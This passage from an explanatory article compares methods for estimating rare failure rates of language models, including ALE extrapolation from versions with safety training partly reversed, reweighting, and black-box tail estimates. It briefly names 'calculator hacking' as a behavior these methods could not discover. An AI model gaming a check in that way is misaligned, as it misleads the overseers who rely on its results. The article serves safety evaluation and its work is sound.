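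ALE makes the failure common by reversing the effect of the safety training by an adjustable amount. In a first attempt, the researchers graded 4,096 runs from four altered versions, about 1/87 of the effort of counting failures directly. A line through the four failure rates gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, both before and after the training. The researchers attribute this accuracy partly to luck.

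The finished method needs graded runs from only one altered version. To choose it, a scan of ungraded runs measures how far each alteration shifts the model's token probabilities. The best choice is a version that fails often but not almost always, because the line bends as the rate approaches 100 percent. In the example, 124 of 1,024 graded runs failed, or 12.1 percent. The token probabilities in those failures also show how quickly they would become rarer if the alteration were weaker, which gives the slope of the line:

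ln(rate in the real model) = ln(rate in the altered model) − slope × distance

The safety-trained model is 5.5 units from the altered one on the paper's scale. With an illustrative slope of 1.6, the estimate is 0.121 × e^(−1.6 × 5.5) = 0.000018, or about 1 in 55,000. If the true slope were 10 percent steeper, the true rate would be lower by a factor of 2.4. The estimate depends on the slope staying the same over a range where nobody has measured it.

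Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from one-line tests and 12 from complete functions. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts in 37 cases, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. ALE worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 graded runs per batch, plus roughly 1,700 to 2,600 ungraded runs per case for the scans. All the tests used versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The comparison covers only rates for which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it can't show how accurate ALE is for rarer failures.

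### Failures the altered model doesn't make

A reader's comment on the post by Pernice and Aranguri gives an example of how these methods can underestimate a rate. Suppose a model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered version says "numbskull" all the time and "buffoon" almost never. An extrapolation from the altered version would find only "numbskull" and estimate the rate of insults at 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

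Something similar happened in the tests of complete functions. In one task, all the failures that direct counting found in two safety-trained versions took a single form, which the altered models rarely or never produced. (The code in question used the safe command and failed the test only because it didn't catch an error.) The table shows each estimate divided by the direct count for these two versions and for one from another task, where the altered model also missed the real failures:

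| Direct count | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 50,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 21 in 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.01 |

Extrapolation was closer each time, but its slope came from failures unlike the real ones, so it may not do as well in other cases. When the altered models produced nearly all the real kinds of failure, reweighting was usually more accurate. A tester can't tell which situation applies without the direct counts that the method is supposed to replace.

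Measuring failure rates too close to 100 percent also causes errors. In one case, 698 of 1,024 altered runs failed, and extrapolation would have overstated the two real rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the runs fail. The researchers added that rule after they had the direct counts for this case, so the rule still needs testing on new cases.

### What an outside tester can do

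Most people who test a chatbot have only its replies, which rules out much of this:

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast | Token probabilities for a chosen sentence, or a hundred or more graded replies to every query |
| Reweighting by Angell and colleagues | The model's weights |
| ALE | Two versions of the model, with all their token probabilities |

Each method also needs someone to name the failure in advance. None of them would have discovered a new behavior such as calculator hacking.

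*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the rate of a rare event in stages, using only prompts and replies. Suppose 10 percent of prompts lead to replies of more than 1,000 tokens. The method then generates more prompts like those and might find that 10 percent of them lead to more than 2,000 tokens, and that 10 percent of that group lead to more than 4,000. The share of prompts that lead to more than 4,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often prompts make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write far too much. The method works only for failures that vary in degree. Because the prompts are artificial, the results are not rates for real use.

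A tester can also settle for a lower bound on the number of replies a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe one. If replies are independent, that number averages 1/p, where p is the chance that a reply to the prompt is unsafe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets a bound for each new prompt, calibrated so that the first unsafe reply comes no earlier for about 90 percent of prompts, or another chosen share. The method requires only replies and an automatic safety check, but the new prompts must come from the same kind of use as those in the calibration.

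### Ranking risks and detecting a doubling

An estimate that is off by a factor of three is often accurate enough to decide which risk to deal with first. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems that work 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time, which have failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the estimates of both rates are within a factor of three of the true values, the first is at least 33 in 100,000 and the second at most 3 in 100,000, so they rank the two systems correctly.

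Forecasts with larger errors rank models less reliably. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two models would write the most effective attack for a fixed budget. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time.

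A doubling is much too small for either method to detect reliably. If a rate doubles and each of two separate estimates can be off by a factor of three, the new rate can appear to be anywhere from less than a quarter of the old rate to 18 times it. ALE's typical errors are smaller, but still too large. In the one-line tests, the ratio of estimate to direct count had a standard deviation of 0.25 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.78. The difference between two independent estimates therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25 = 0.35 orders of magnitude. For 80 percent power, the true change must be 2.8 times that standard deviation, or 0.99 orders of magnitude, which is nearly a tenfold change. Some of the variation comes from the direct counts, so ALE may do a little better. Direct counting would require about 2.35 million replies per model to detect a doubling from 1 in 100,000.

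ALE can also estimate the rates before and after safety training from the same batch, so that many of the errors cancel. But the ratio of the extrapolated rates then depends only on the slope over one unit of distance. With a slope of 1.6, the rate before training is e^1.6, or about 5, times the rate after it. ALE gives an extrapolated estimate only when the slope is positive, so the extrapolated rate is always lower after training. To find out whether training made the failure more common, a tester has to use the reweighted estimate or direct counts.
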